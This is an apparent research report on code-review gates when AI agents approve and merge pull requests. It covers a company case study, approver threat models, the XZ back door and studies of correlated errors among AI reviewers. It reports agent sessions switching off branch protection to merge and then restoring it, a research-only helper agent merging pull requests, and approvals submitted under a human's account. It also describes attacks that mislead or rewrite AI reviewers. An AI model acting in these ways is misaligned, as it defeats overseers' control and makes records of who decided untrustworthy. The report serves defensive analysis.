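Nobody can now work out how many of the 71 changes that reached main a person decided to accept. Manji made some of these decisions himself and had a session submit the approval. He left others to sessions that he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub's record is the same in both cases. The transcripts show which session issued each approval command, but not who made the decision.

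Some of the other 192 approvals may not have been human decisions either. Manji had transcripts only from his own computer, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of the engineers' approvals. One engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

The 71 approvals also differ from the loophole of 2022, in which one developer controlled both the change and its approval. At Bashi AI, an engineer who wanted to slip in a harmful change would still have had to get it past Manji or his reviewing session. The engineer and the lead may therefore have remained separate parties, even where the lead had left the decision to an agent. But the company couldn't show that a person had used any judgement in approving the changes, though an auditor would probably assume so from the record.

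Manji expects an auditor to look at the changes that reached the live product, and 43 of the 71 had reached it by the end of the study. He proposes telling auditors that agents submit some approvals, and keeping a record that a person with authority owned each decision.

An approval causes less confusion when an agent submits it openly. When GitHub's Copilot approves a pull request, it does so under its own name, so the team can see that a model gave the approval and can stop such approvals from counting. The team could not do that if the approval appeared under a colleague's name.

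### Checking the gate from the records

Manji did not simply trust GitHub to have enforced the two conditions. He recomputed them from GitHub's records for every merge. A merge passes his check only if both of the following are true:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the head revision. This must be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
- The required test ran on the head revision before the merge. If it ran more than once, the latest run to start before the merge must have succeeded, and must also have finished before the merge.

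An approval of an earlier commit therefore doesn't count, and neither does a test that passed only after the merge. The check retrieves every attempt at a test, so it still finds an earlier failure when a rerun after the merge succeeds.

Any merge into a protected branch should pass, as long as nobody has switched enforcement off. The check is useful because it finds the merges that enforcement did not cover. These are the results, again leaving out the bot's updates:

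| Period | Merges | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October, when the team followed the rule with exceptions | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| From 3 October, main only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

In the earliest period, approval was usually the missing evidence. The required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 of them had no approval from another account, and 22 more had one for an earlier version.

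The check also exposed a mistake in the team's log. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a script merged four changes and recorded that they had passed their tests. It had read a combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required test. Three of the changes had failed that test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

The whole check took about 1,000 read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run it regularly. But like the gate, it compares accounts, and the 71 merges pass it. It can show that another account approved the right version in time, but not that another party made the decision.

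### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The six merges that failed the check after 3 October all came from a single command that an agent ran on 14 October. Agents had redesigned part of the product's front end as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one builds on the branch of the one below. The stack had eight pull requests, and only the bottom one was due to merge into main. An engineer approved all eight by 17:15. Less than two minutes later, the session in charge of merging began to merge the upper seven into the branches below them, starting from the top, and it finished in 58 seconds.

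Each merge added a commit to the next pull request down, giving it a new head revision. When the session merged that pull request a few seconds later, the engineer's approval was still for the old revision, and no test had started on the new one. Only the top pull request, which had nothing above it to change its head, still had a valid approval and test result. GitHub allowed all seven merges because branch protection covered main and the production branch, but not the working branches in between. Tests on the six new revisions began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

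The gate on main then worked as intended. The bottom pull request now contained the whole redesign, with 1,325 changed lines across 56 files. Its head had changed too, so GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval. The session could merge it only after the engineer approved the new version and the test passed.

The session broke no rule, since the company's policy covered only main and production, and Manji considers it reasonable to gate only the combined change. But the history now shows the technical lead merging seven pull requests, six of them with outdated approvals. Nothing marks those approvals as outdated, so an auditor counting approvals in an exported list would probably treat them as valid.

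Approvals often become outdated. Of the 332 pull requests the team merged from 28 September, again excluding the bot's, 84 had at least one approval dismissed by GitHub because of a later commit. All but one received a new approval before merging. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a rule can cover every branch whose name matches a pattern, so a team could extend this protection to its stacks. Each step would then need a new approval and another test run, even though the code has to pass the gate on main anyway.

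### An approver that can switch off the gate

Manji's account could change branch protection as well as approve pull requests, so any session that used it could suspend the rule requiring an approval, and sessions did so several times. On 25 September one session extended the rule to administrators, whom GitHub exempts by default. About an hour later another session exempted them again, merged nine pull requests with its helper agents, and then restored the rule. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, scripts temporarily lifted the rule for administrators to make individual merges, as part of a recorded emergency response to a security problem.

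Manji describes the exceptions from 29 September onward as deliberate, so they are not evidence that agents escaped control. But in the five days to 2 October, 17 changes entered main or production without the evidence the rule required. The team later approved 13 of them but never the other four. Sessions made every branch protection change in the transcripts, although a person could have made others on GitHub's website that the transcripts would not show.

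Anyone who can change a merge gate's settings does not need another party's consent, so Sandhu's objection to one programmer controlling every step still applies. In Chen and colleagues' terms, anyone using Manji's account was a coalition of one, even while GitHub was enforcing the approval rule.

Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. On 19 August, a helper agent that had been told to research and report back without taking any action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

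Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 corrections for later sessions to read after agents made mistakes. Mechanisms fully enforced three of them and partly enforced seven, while the other 35 were only text. This split is approximate because a model helped sort the corrections and no second person repeated the work. Branch protection has blocked unapproved merges into main since 3 October, but a session told not to merge can still merge an approved pull request.

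### How far one company's experience goes

The study covers one company, one repository and three people, and it ended two weeks after the full rule took effect. Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper. He plans to publish his scripts and summary tables, but not the transcripts, which contain confidential material, so outsiders won't be able to confirm that sessions submitted the 71 approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence, so Manji's account of how an auditor would interpret it is a prediction.

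The central finding still seems fairly solid. It rests on matching commands in the transcripts to events on GitHub, and 29 of the 30 matches Manji checked by hand were right. The result is also awkward for a company about to be audited. The study shows that a merge gate can work as configured and still leave no evidence of who made a decision, but it can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

### Who executes a merge and who decides it

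A much larger study, *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026), had the same problem. It examined 29,585 completed pull requests, most from April to September 2025, involving five AI coding tools. For each, it recorded who made the first commit and which account merged it.

An automated account carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it, so the bot was probably carrying out that person's decision. The other 21 had no recorded review, and the log doesn't show whether someone had set the repository to merge any change that passed its tests, someone had waived a rule once, or an agent had made the decision.

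Chung and Hassan treat those 21 pull requests, 0.07% of the total, as an upper limit on merges that agents decided alone, and conclude that people still hold nearly all the authority to merge. But this limit holds only if agents did not merge changes through people's accounts. The study counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". An ordinary account used by agents, as Manji's was, could count as human. From 28 September, his account made 317 merges, and sessions started or scheduled at least 286 of them.

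The same method may affect the study's other main result. Chung and Hassan found that agents began nearly all the pull requests involving Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people began nearly all those involving OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. Part of this difference could come from which account each tool uses to save its work.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines what the makers of AI coding tools publish about responsibility. Cursor's terms of service make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But Cursor also sells a product that evaluates pull requests against criteria the user sets once, and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber point out that the record is the same whether a person or the product made the judgement, so it doesn't show whether the user evaluated anything. They also found that GitHub's audit log records that someone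 submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change.

The study covers published documents rather than what teams do, and it has not been peer reviewed. It is more reliable on what the documents contain than on what they leave out. Later readers refuted five of eight claims that something was undocumented.

### Separate identities for agents

Manji's main recommendation is to give each agent role its own identity and to let only people hold credentials that can give a required approval. GitHub would then record an agent's approval as the agent's. A separate identity also lets a platform treat agents differently from people. GitHub, for example, treats its own coding agent like an outside contributor. When the agent pushes a change, the repository's automated jobs wait for a person's permission to run, because those jobs may have access to secrets. But in *Optionally skip approval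 for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub announced a setting that lets administrators remove this wait so that teams can work faster.

A separate identity is not enough, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an identity to submit reviews. A separate identity can even bring back the problem of 2022. Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an agent to rewrite the login page, and the agent opens the pull request under its own name. If the engineer then approves it, the gate counts two parties, although only one person was involved.

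GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that your approval of a pull request from its Copilot agent doesn't count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. GitHub's other wording of the rule makes clear that "your" refers to the person who asked Copilot for the change.

It is debatable whether an engineer who requests a change is the same party as the agent that writes it. The engineer did not write the code, and might well notice a mistake in it or a line that the agent added because of a prompt injection, so the engineer's review is a second check against those dangers. It offers no protection against an engineer who wants a back door in the login page, because that engineer could ask for one and then approve it. GitHub's rule also guards against this, but it requires a second person even for harmless changes, and a developer working alone may not have one.

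The rule applies only to GitHub's own coding agent, and only in repositories that require approvals. At Bashi AI, sessions opened pull requests as Manji, so GitHub's ordinary ban on self-approval applied instead. Of the 263 merges into main, 185 were changes from his account that an engineer's account had approved. In this respect, sharing his account kept the author and approver separate, which a new identity for the agent might not have done. But neither rule stops an agent from approving a colleague's change through its user's account, as Manji's sessions did.

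### Reserving approval for people

Manji suggests listing only people in a CODEOWNERS file and adding a protection rule that requires an owner's approval, so that agents' approvals don't count. Agents could still review and comment, but a change would need a listed person's approval to merge.

GitHub's *About code owners* explains that when a line in the CODEOWNERS file lists several people, approval from any one of them is enough. A file with no owner needs no owner's approval, so CODEOWNERS needs a line that covers the whole repository. A later line can override that one for particular folders, and GitHub skips any line with a syntax error. The CODEOWNERS file itself also needs an owner, or someone could change it without an owner's approval.

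Even a perfect list identifies only accounts, not who is using them. If Bashi AI had adopted one, Manji's account would presumably have been on it, and approvals from his sessions would still have counted. The list works only if agents cannot use the accounts on it, which may be hard to guarantee because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues noted, coding assistants typically run where they can reach their user's credentials.

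Manji similarly argues that a record of a person's decision is not independent evidence of that decision if an agent can write the record. A session identifier on a review has the same weakness, because the agent could supply a false one unless the platform ties the identifier to the agent's identity.

The power to change branch protection should also belong only to people. Agents should have no administrator rights, and the protection rules should apply to administrators too. An administrator could still suspend the gate, so Manji would log every change to the settings and the reason for it. He had to reconstruct the history of his own settings from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write, because the company's GitHub plan did not give him access to the audit log he needed.

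On GitHub, any person or program that can write to a repository can also report the result of a required check, so an agent could in principle report that its own change had passed. A team can set GitHub to accept the result only from a specific app.

GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the last person to push, but it is less clear whether that setting would have helped. For some of the 71 merges, Manji's account had also made the last push, which brought the branch up to date with main. The setting might have blocked his account's approval in those cases, but Manji has not tested whether GitHub counts such an update as a push that needs review.

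Most of these remedies are still proposals. During the study, the team adopted only one item on Manji's checklist, which was to make its merge script read the result of the required test. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using his account. He plans to give them their own identity before the auditor tests the company's controls.

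## What a compromised approver can do and what limits the damage

When only one party can approve changes, an attacker gains the most by controlling that party. An approver is compromised if an attacker can get it to approve a change or can issue the approval directly. In the online shop, the triage agent has a read-only token and the fixing agent can write only to its own branches, so every change to the live site must go through the approver. These restrictions no longer keep out harmful changes if an attacker controls the approver.

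Without separation, a single agent that read strangers' reports and merged its own changes could do at least as much damage if compromised, and it would be easier for an attacker to reach. Separation leaves fewer parties that an attacker could compromise to get a harmful change merged. A team can concentrate on protecting those parties, but if that protection fails, the safeguards elsewhere won't stop the change.

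The shop's approver still needs a harmful change to approve, and the merge gate won't let it approve its own pull request. This is a weak obstacle, because a member of the public could file a report that misleads the fixing agent into writing a harmful change. If the approver can write to the fixing agent's branch, it could also add the harmful lines itself, unless the repository requires someone else to approve the last push.

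### Kinds of compromise

A deceived approver still has sole use of its credentials and follows its proper instructions, but wrongly believes that a harmful change is safe. A person or an AI might accept a false explanation, and an AI might also obey an instruction hidden in the material it reads. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that AI reviewers sometimes approved code that was still exploitable. The attacker has to deceive the approver again for each new change, and each attempt leaves a pull request that somebody else could inspect.

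An attacker with stolen credentials can approve changes without the approver ever seeing them, so the approver's skill no longer matters. The attacker keeps this access until the owner revokes the right credential, which Cline at first failed to do. A person may notice an approval they did not give, but an AI approver that starts each review with no memory of earlier ones would not. Another program would have to look for approvals with no matching review.

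Someone who alters an approver's instructions can make even an honest and careful approver accept harmful changes, because the instructions define what counts as acceptable. One edit affects every decision until somebody notices it. This is a particular danger for a fixed rule, which anyone with access can rewrite, even though text in a pull request can't argue for a different result.

An approver may be hostile from the start, such as an employee who plans sabotage or a model that someone has trained to favour certain changes. Its credentials are genuine and its instructions are unaltered. Replacing its credentials or restoring its policy doesn't help, because the same approver would receive them. The team has to remove the approver and re-examine the changes it accepted.

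### One compromised party at a time

The table shows whether a harmful change can reach the shop's live site when an attacker controls one party and the others do their jobs. If there are two approvers, the attacker controls only one. The table assumes that an honest approver recognises and refuses any harmful change, and that a compromised approver has a harmful change to approve. Independent tests are those that run on a service the agents do not control and that the pull request cannot edit.

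| Party compromised | One approver | One approver and independent tests | Two approvers with separate credentials | One approver, and a person on sensitive paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | No | No | No | No |
| Fixing agent | No | No | No | No |
| Review agent | No | No | No | No |
| Approver | Yes | Yes, if the tests miss the harm | No | Yes, outside the sensitive paths |
| Merge service | Only if it can bypass the gate | Only if it can bypass the gate | Only if it can bypass the gate | Only if it can bypass the gate |
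| Deployment step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The top three rows show the benefit of separation. GitHub builds a similar restriction into its own coding agent, which cannot approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. But the results in these rows depend heavily on the approver recognising harm. If a compromised fixing agent writes a flaw that the approver overlooks, the flaw reaches main in the one-approver arrangement, and the attacker succeeds by deceiving the approver rather than compromising it.

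Independent tests can stop a compromised approver from accepting a harmful change, but only if somebody thought to test for that kind of harm. They would catch a change that breaks the checkout page, but probably not one that sends a copy of each order to an outsider while the page works normally.

Requiring a person to approve changes on sensitive paths still lets a compromised approver approve changes to the rest of the code. It may also let that person approve sensitive changes alone. If their approval satisfies both the rule for the path and the general rule that every change needs one approval, an attacker who steals their login can change sensitive code, such as payment code.

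The merge service is safe to the extent that the repository applies the same branch protection to it as to everyone else. A team that exempts the service for convenience lets it merge unapproved code. A compromised deployment step is worse, because it can install a program on the live servers without touching the repository. All four arrangements govern only merging, so none of them restricts the deployment step. Cline's stolen publishing token was a real example of this risk.

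### An approver that also controls the gate

Suppose the shop gives its approver administrator rights over the repository, perhaps so that it can clear a stuck merge. The approver can now remove each of the safeguards that limited it in the table:

- It can stop requiring the independent tests, or let the gate accept results from a service the attacker controls.
- It can reduce the required approvals from two to one, or to none.
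- It can delete the rule that reserves sensitive paths for people, or take the payment folder off the list.
- It can exempt itself from the remaining rules.

Every cell in the approver's row becomes "Yes". The approver also no longer needs anyone else to open a pull request, because it can suspend the approval rule and merge its own code.

If the shop also uses Copilot, an administrator can widen the range of paths that Copilot may approve. In June 2026, GitHub added content exclusion to Copilot's reviews, which lets administrators keep chosen files from the reviewer (GitHub, 2026). This protects confidential files, but an attacker with administrator rights could use it to stop Copilot from reviewing a file.

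An administrator can also restore the original settings afterwards, as agent sessions did at Bashi AI, so only a record of settings changes would show what had happened.

Rules set above the repository level can remain in force even if an approver with administrator rights is compromised. For example, an organisation's owner can turn off Copilot's approvals across the organisation, and a repository administrator cannot reverse that. Anthropic advises teams to disable bypassing of the protection rules and to keep code owners' credentials away from agents. The simplest remedy is to give the approver no administrator rights.

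### The XZ Utils back door

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In 2024, a person or group using the name Jia Tan, who had real authority over the project, hid a back door in two of its releases. The back door would have let an attacker run commands on some systems without logging in.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how Jia Tan got that authority. Jia Tan submitted a harmless patch in October 2021 and more harmless patches after it, and Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, began to accept them. From April 2022, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could write to the repository directly, and in March 2023 published their first release of the program.

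Jia Tan's influence soon went beyond merging. Collin had already set up a shared address for bug reports, and Jia Tan redirected reports from Google's automated testing service and later took control of the project's web page. An outsider who found a fault might therefore have reported it to Jia Tan, who had caused it. When a testing tool began to show errors in early March 2024, Jia Tan published a misleading fix and then altered the back door to stop the errors.

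Stricter merge rules would have helped only partly. Jia Tan, one of XZ's two maintainers, could merge changes without the consent of the other, Collin. Requiring both to approve would still have missed some of the malicious code, because it was only in the package that users downloaded, not in the repository. Collin might also have missed a flaw. The project's history lists him as the person who accepted a later change in which a tiny typo disabled one of the program's protections.

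Andres Freund, who was not part of the project, was measuring a computer's performance when he noticed that failed logins were using a lot of processor time (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*). He traced the cause to XZ and reported it on 28 March, 33 days after the first release with the back door.

By then the compromised package had reached several Linux distributions, including Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Not every distribution that received the package was exposed. Arch Linux, for instance, did not connect its login service to XZ in the way the back door needed. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes the spread as limited to some testing distributions and openSUSE's Tumbleweed, which delivers new versions continuously.

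The case shows the risk of basing trust on past behaviour. A team may give an AI approver more power after months in which its decisions matched those of human reviewers. Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before the attack. Such a record is good evidence of competence, but a hostile party can build one on purpose.

### Who may change the approver

An attacker may find it easier to change an AI approver's instructions than to deceive it or steal its credentials. Teams often keep these instructions in the same repository as the code, so a pull request could edit both. If the approver reads the pull request's version of the instructions, the attacker could change the rules for reviewing that same request.

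Claude Approvals reads its policy from the default branch, so a looser policy proposed in a pull request doesn't apply until it merges. Greptile, another AI review product, reads its approval policy from the branch that the pull request would merge into, so a pull request "cannot loosen the policy for itself", according to its documentation.

GitHub made the opposite choice for Copilot's reviews. Since 17 July 2026, according to GitHub (2026), Copilot has read its custom instructions from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes. GitHub did this so that developers could try out new instructions before merging them. Reading instructions from that branch was fairly harmless while Copilot could only comment, but about six weeks later GitHub let administrators allow it to approve changes.

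GitHub's current documentation of Copilot code review covers both features on one page and makes no exception for approvals. The author of a pull request therefore appears able to change the instructions that Copilot follows when deciding whether to approve it. It is unclear how far this could sway the decision, because GitHub's own prompts and systems also shape the review.

A team that turns on Copilot's approvals should therefore keep the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, and require a person to approve any change to them. Copilot reads instructions from its own instruction files and skills, from AGENTS.md and, since July, from files written for other companies' tools, such as CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. GitHub's *Copilot organization custom instructions are generally available* (2026) describes instructions that an organisation's administrators can set outside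 the repository, so no pull request can edit them.

Reading the policy from the default branch prevents a pull request from changing the policy used to approve it, but an attacker could still loosen the policy in one pull request and exploit it in a later one. If the approver may accept changes to its own policy, a single bad decision could become permanent. Policy changes therefore need stricter approval than the changes the policy governs, and that approval must come from someone other than the approver.

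AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* offers a way to decide how strict. It sorts changes to agents into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor changes to a prompt's wording, logging settings | Automated checks |
| 2, medium risk | New tool connections, a restructured prompt, different model settings | Automated checks and peer review |
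| 3, high risk | More autonomy, new kinds of tools, a different model, changes to guardrails | Automated checks and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner |

An AI approver is a guardrail for the rest of the pipeline, so most changes to its policy belong in Tier 3. Changes to the wording of its prompt are harder to classify. Changing "must" to "should" in the shop's rule on payment code is a one-word edit, but it could let the approver accept changes it used to refuse. AWS limits Tier 1 to edits that cannot materially alter an agent's behaviour, which would exclude this one, but whoever classifies the edit has to recognise that. It would be safer to treat every change to the wording of an approver's prompt as high risk.

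AWS also recommends a plan for approvers who do not respond in time. Low-risk changes could go ahead automatically, while riskier ones would pass to a backup approver. Automatic approval would be a bad rule for changes to an approver's own policy, since an attacker who got such a change classed as low-risk would only have to wait for it to be approved.

The team may not control every change to its approver. GitHub chooses the mix of models and prompts that Copilot's reviewer runs on, and customers cannot switch the model. AWS would put a change of model in its highest tier, but GitHub can change the model without any customer's approval. A team could still notice a large change in the reviewer's behavior by regularly giving it the same set of pull requests, some with known flaws.

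### Limits before a change merges

A path restriction limits where a compromised approver can do harm, whatever caused the compromise. It works best when the merge gate enforces it. Claude Approvals' policy restricts what the agent chooses to approve, so a thief with the agent's credential could ignore it, but a rule in the gate would still apply. The approver must not be able to edit the restriction, and it can still approve harmful changes on the paths it is allowed.

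The allowed paths should also cover only files the approver reads. Copilot does not review files such as package.json, which list the outside software a program depends on. A change to such a file can bring in code from a stranger, so a team should leave the approval to someone who will read the change.

Giving an AI reviewer the power to block changes is much safer than letting it approve them. Anthropic's Code Review does neither by default, but a team can write a check that reads its findings and stops a merge when any are serious. If an attacker deceives that reviewer, steals its credentials or rewrites its instructions, the most the reviewer can do in the merge process is fail to block bad changes or block good ones. Blocking good changes can still do harm, for example by delaying an urgent security fix. Someone else also has to approve changes, and that approver is still open to every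 kind of compromise.

A blocking check should also require a completed review of the head revision. Code Review returns a neutral result when it fails or times out, and it skips reviews once an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap. If the team's check looked only for serious findings, it might treat a failed or skipped review as a clean one.

Requiring several approvers protects well against one stolen credential, one altered policy or one hostile approver. It does less against deception, because the same convincing explanation may mislead them all. The approvers also have to be separate in practice. If two AI approvers read the same policy file, altering it compromises both, and if the credentials for two accounts are stored on the same computer, one thief may steal both.

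### Limits after a change merges

Delaying a release, or giving it to a small group first, gives people time to find problems. The XZ back door had reached testing versions of Linux, but not the more widely used stable ones, when Freund found it. Delay is most useful against stolen credentials, because the real owner may notice an approval they did not give. It is less useful against a patient, hostile approver, who can design a flaw that causes no symptoms during the trial and may also try to shorten the delay. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer to get the new version included, and accounts that appeared to be working with Jia Tan pressed Debian to update.

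Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, can work against all four kinds of compromise once someone discovers the harm. AWS recommends testing rollback every quarter and triggering it automatically when an agent's quality falls below a set threshold. A back door that leaves the site working would not trigger an automatic rollback, and no rollback can recover data an attacker has already copied.

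Which version the team restores also matters. Debian returned to XZ 5.4.5 on the day of Freund's report. The last release Collin built was 5.4.1, so 5.4.5 also dated from Jia Tan's time as maintainer. Debian then stopped its builds and rebuilt the machines that produce its packages, in case the malicious code had spread to them. In the shop, a rollback should not need the usual approver's consent, because a compromised approver could refuse it. But whoever can order a rollback needs limits too, or an attacker could restore an old version with a known flaw.

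A log lets the team list everything a compromised approver accepted and decide what to re-examine, though it prevents nothing by itself. Anthropic treats the pull request's history as the audit record, which is convenient, but a team that suspects an administrator also needs a copy that the administrator cannot alter. The log should also include changes to the approver's policy, so that the team can tell which approvals an altered policy affected.

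Logs help least when the approver was deceived or the credentials were stolen. A deceived approver's decision looks like any other honest decision in the log, and a thief's approvals appear under the owner's name. The recorded name can also be forged. The XZ timeline concludes that Collin probably accepted the change with the typo, but does not rule out that Jia Tan forged his name in the project's history.

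## Whether a second AI reviewer adds independent judgement

Two AI approvers with separate credentials and policies give some protection against a stolen login or an altered policy, even if they make identical mistakes. The second approver helps against honest mistakes only if it notices harmful changes that the first one misses. Monperrus's proposal to require several agents to agree therefore depends on the agents making different mistakes.

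### Joint misses and false blocks

Suppose the online shop requires approval from two AI reviewers, and each misses 10% of bad changes. All figures in this example are illustrative. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad changes, so the second reviewer catches 90% of the bad changes the first misses.

Two reviewers' misses are correlated if each is more likely to miss a bad change when the other has missed it. The correlation, r, is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same changes. If each reviewer misses a share p of bad changes, the share that both miss is p² + rp(1 − p). For p = 0.1, this is 1% when r = 0 and 5.5% when r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, one reviewer misses 55% of the bad changes that the other missed, instead of 10% at r = 0.

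Requiring both approvals also blocks more good changes, because either reviewer can block a change. If each wrongly blocks 5% of good changes and these errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they block about 7.4%.

If the shop's agents proposed 10,000 good changes and 100 bad ones in a year, a single reviewer would let through 10 bad changes and block 500 good ones. Two reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error would let through five or six bad changes and block about 740 good ones. Someone has to sort out each wrongly blocked change, so the shop might accept the extra blocked changes for payment code but not for its help pages.

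### An attacker can search for shared misses

This arithmetic treats bad changes as a random sample, but an attacker needs only one change that both reviewers miss, and can search for it. If both reviewers are commercial products, the attacker may be able to run them on a private copy of the code and rewrite the change until both approve it. If every attempt had the same chance of success, this would take an average of 100 attempts at a joint miss rate of 1%, and about 18 at 5.5%. Independence between the reviewers therefore makes the search longer but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need fewer attempts.

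*When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that carefully worded pull request descriptions can get known vulnerabilities past AI reviewers. It also points out that attackers can refine the wording using publicly visible review settings, while the reviewer has one chance to notice.

A low average correlation can also hide a weakness that some reviewers share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. In one experiment they changed the answer key so that judges biased towards an answer's position were wrong together on a growing share of cases. As that share rose to 20%, the average correlation among the ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority decisions became less reliable. Even among cases where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, only 79%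 of the decisions were right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In another dataset, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

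The 60% figure cannot be used as r in the shop's example because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An approver can be wrong about a bad change only by approving it, so the merge gate depends on how often both models are wrong at all.

A reviewer may also be too lenient towards an author that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity by how much more two models' answers agreed than would be expected from their accuracy alone. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

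Kim and colleagues' work suggests that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself. In the shop, a reviewer might likewise accept a flaw it would have introduced itself.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They didn't show that similarity causes the leniency, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar without making it worse. Their measure of similarity relied on multiple-choice questions.

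Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in much newer models. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers to compare. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, the shop's two reviewers would both miss 6% of bad changes, compared with 1% if they were independent.

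Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if they judged independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.39, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

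Some of this correlation could come from questions that are hard for any judge. In Kohli's main analysis, differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and at most about a third in any variation of the analysis. The cause hardly matters for a merge gate, because a flaw that is hard for everyone to see still gets through. A more serious limitation is that Kohli used the majority opinions of 100 people as the correct answers, often for ambiguous sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

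### Shared misses in real code

*Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) is closer to the shop's situation because it deals with reviewing code rather than judging answers. The study has since appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. The researchers took C, C++ and C# code from real conversations between developers and ChatGPT, confirmed 56 vulnerabilities by hand, and asked three models to find and fix them.

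Of the 56 flaws, GPT-4.1 missed 10, GPT-5 missed 12 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed 11. All three missed the same six, whereas about 0.4 shared misses would be expected if their misses were independent. The issue-by-issue results imply a correlation of about 0.5 between GPT-5's misses and Opus 4.1's, and about 0.7 between GPT-4.1's misses and those of each other model. GPT-4.1's errors were therefore no closer to those of the other OpenAI model than to those of Anthropic's. These correlations are rough because there were only 56 flaws, but they are similar to the one Hossain and colleagues measured on a different task.

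The study also compared flaws in code that people had supplied with flaws in code that ChatGPT had written. These are the numbers each model found:

| Reviewer | Flaws in people's code (25) | Flaws in ChatGPT's code (31) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (80%) | 26 (84%) |
| GPT-5 | 21 (84%) | 23 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 (76%) | 26 (84%) |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that all three models did slightly better on code written by people, but only GPT-5 did. In their summary, GPT-4.1 found 22 of the 25 flaws in that code, but their issue-by-issue results list 20, which fits their total for that model. Taken together, the three models found about 80% of the flaws in each group.

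The results therefore give no sign that AI reviewers generally miss more flaws in AI-written code than in people's. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found 80% of the flaws in people's code but only 45% of those in ChatGPT's, though the sample had only 32 flaws. Newer models may have improved. But older GPT models had written the code, so none of the three was reviewing its own work, and the study can't show whether a model overlooks the kinds of flaws it tends to write.

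Models can also raise the same false alarm. One file contained only a harmless line that printed a log message, but all three models reported several weaknesses in it, and one type of weakness appeared in all three reports. The researchers had explicitly asked for security problems, which may have encouraged this. If two approvers raise the same false alarm, the second does no further harm, but it can't help anyone recognise the mistake.

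### What two reviewers may share

Two AI reviewers can make the same mistakes because they run on the same model or on models trained on similar data. They may also have the same prompt and read the same material, including the author's explanation of the change. The table shows which of these causes each remedy can remove.

| What the reviewers share | Fresh context | Another model family | Evidence from running the code |
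|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | No | Yes | No, but adds evidence that doesn't depend on the model |
| Similar training data | No | Partly at best | No, but adds evidence that doesn't depend on the training |
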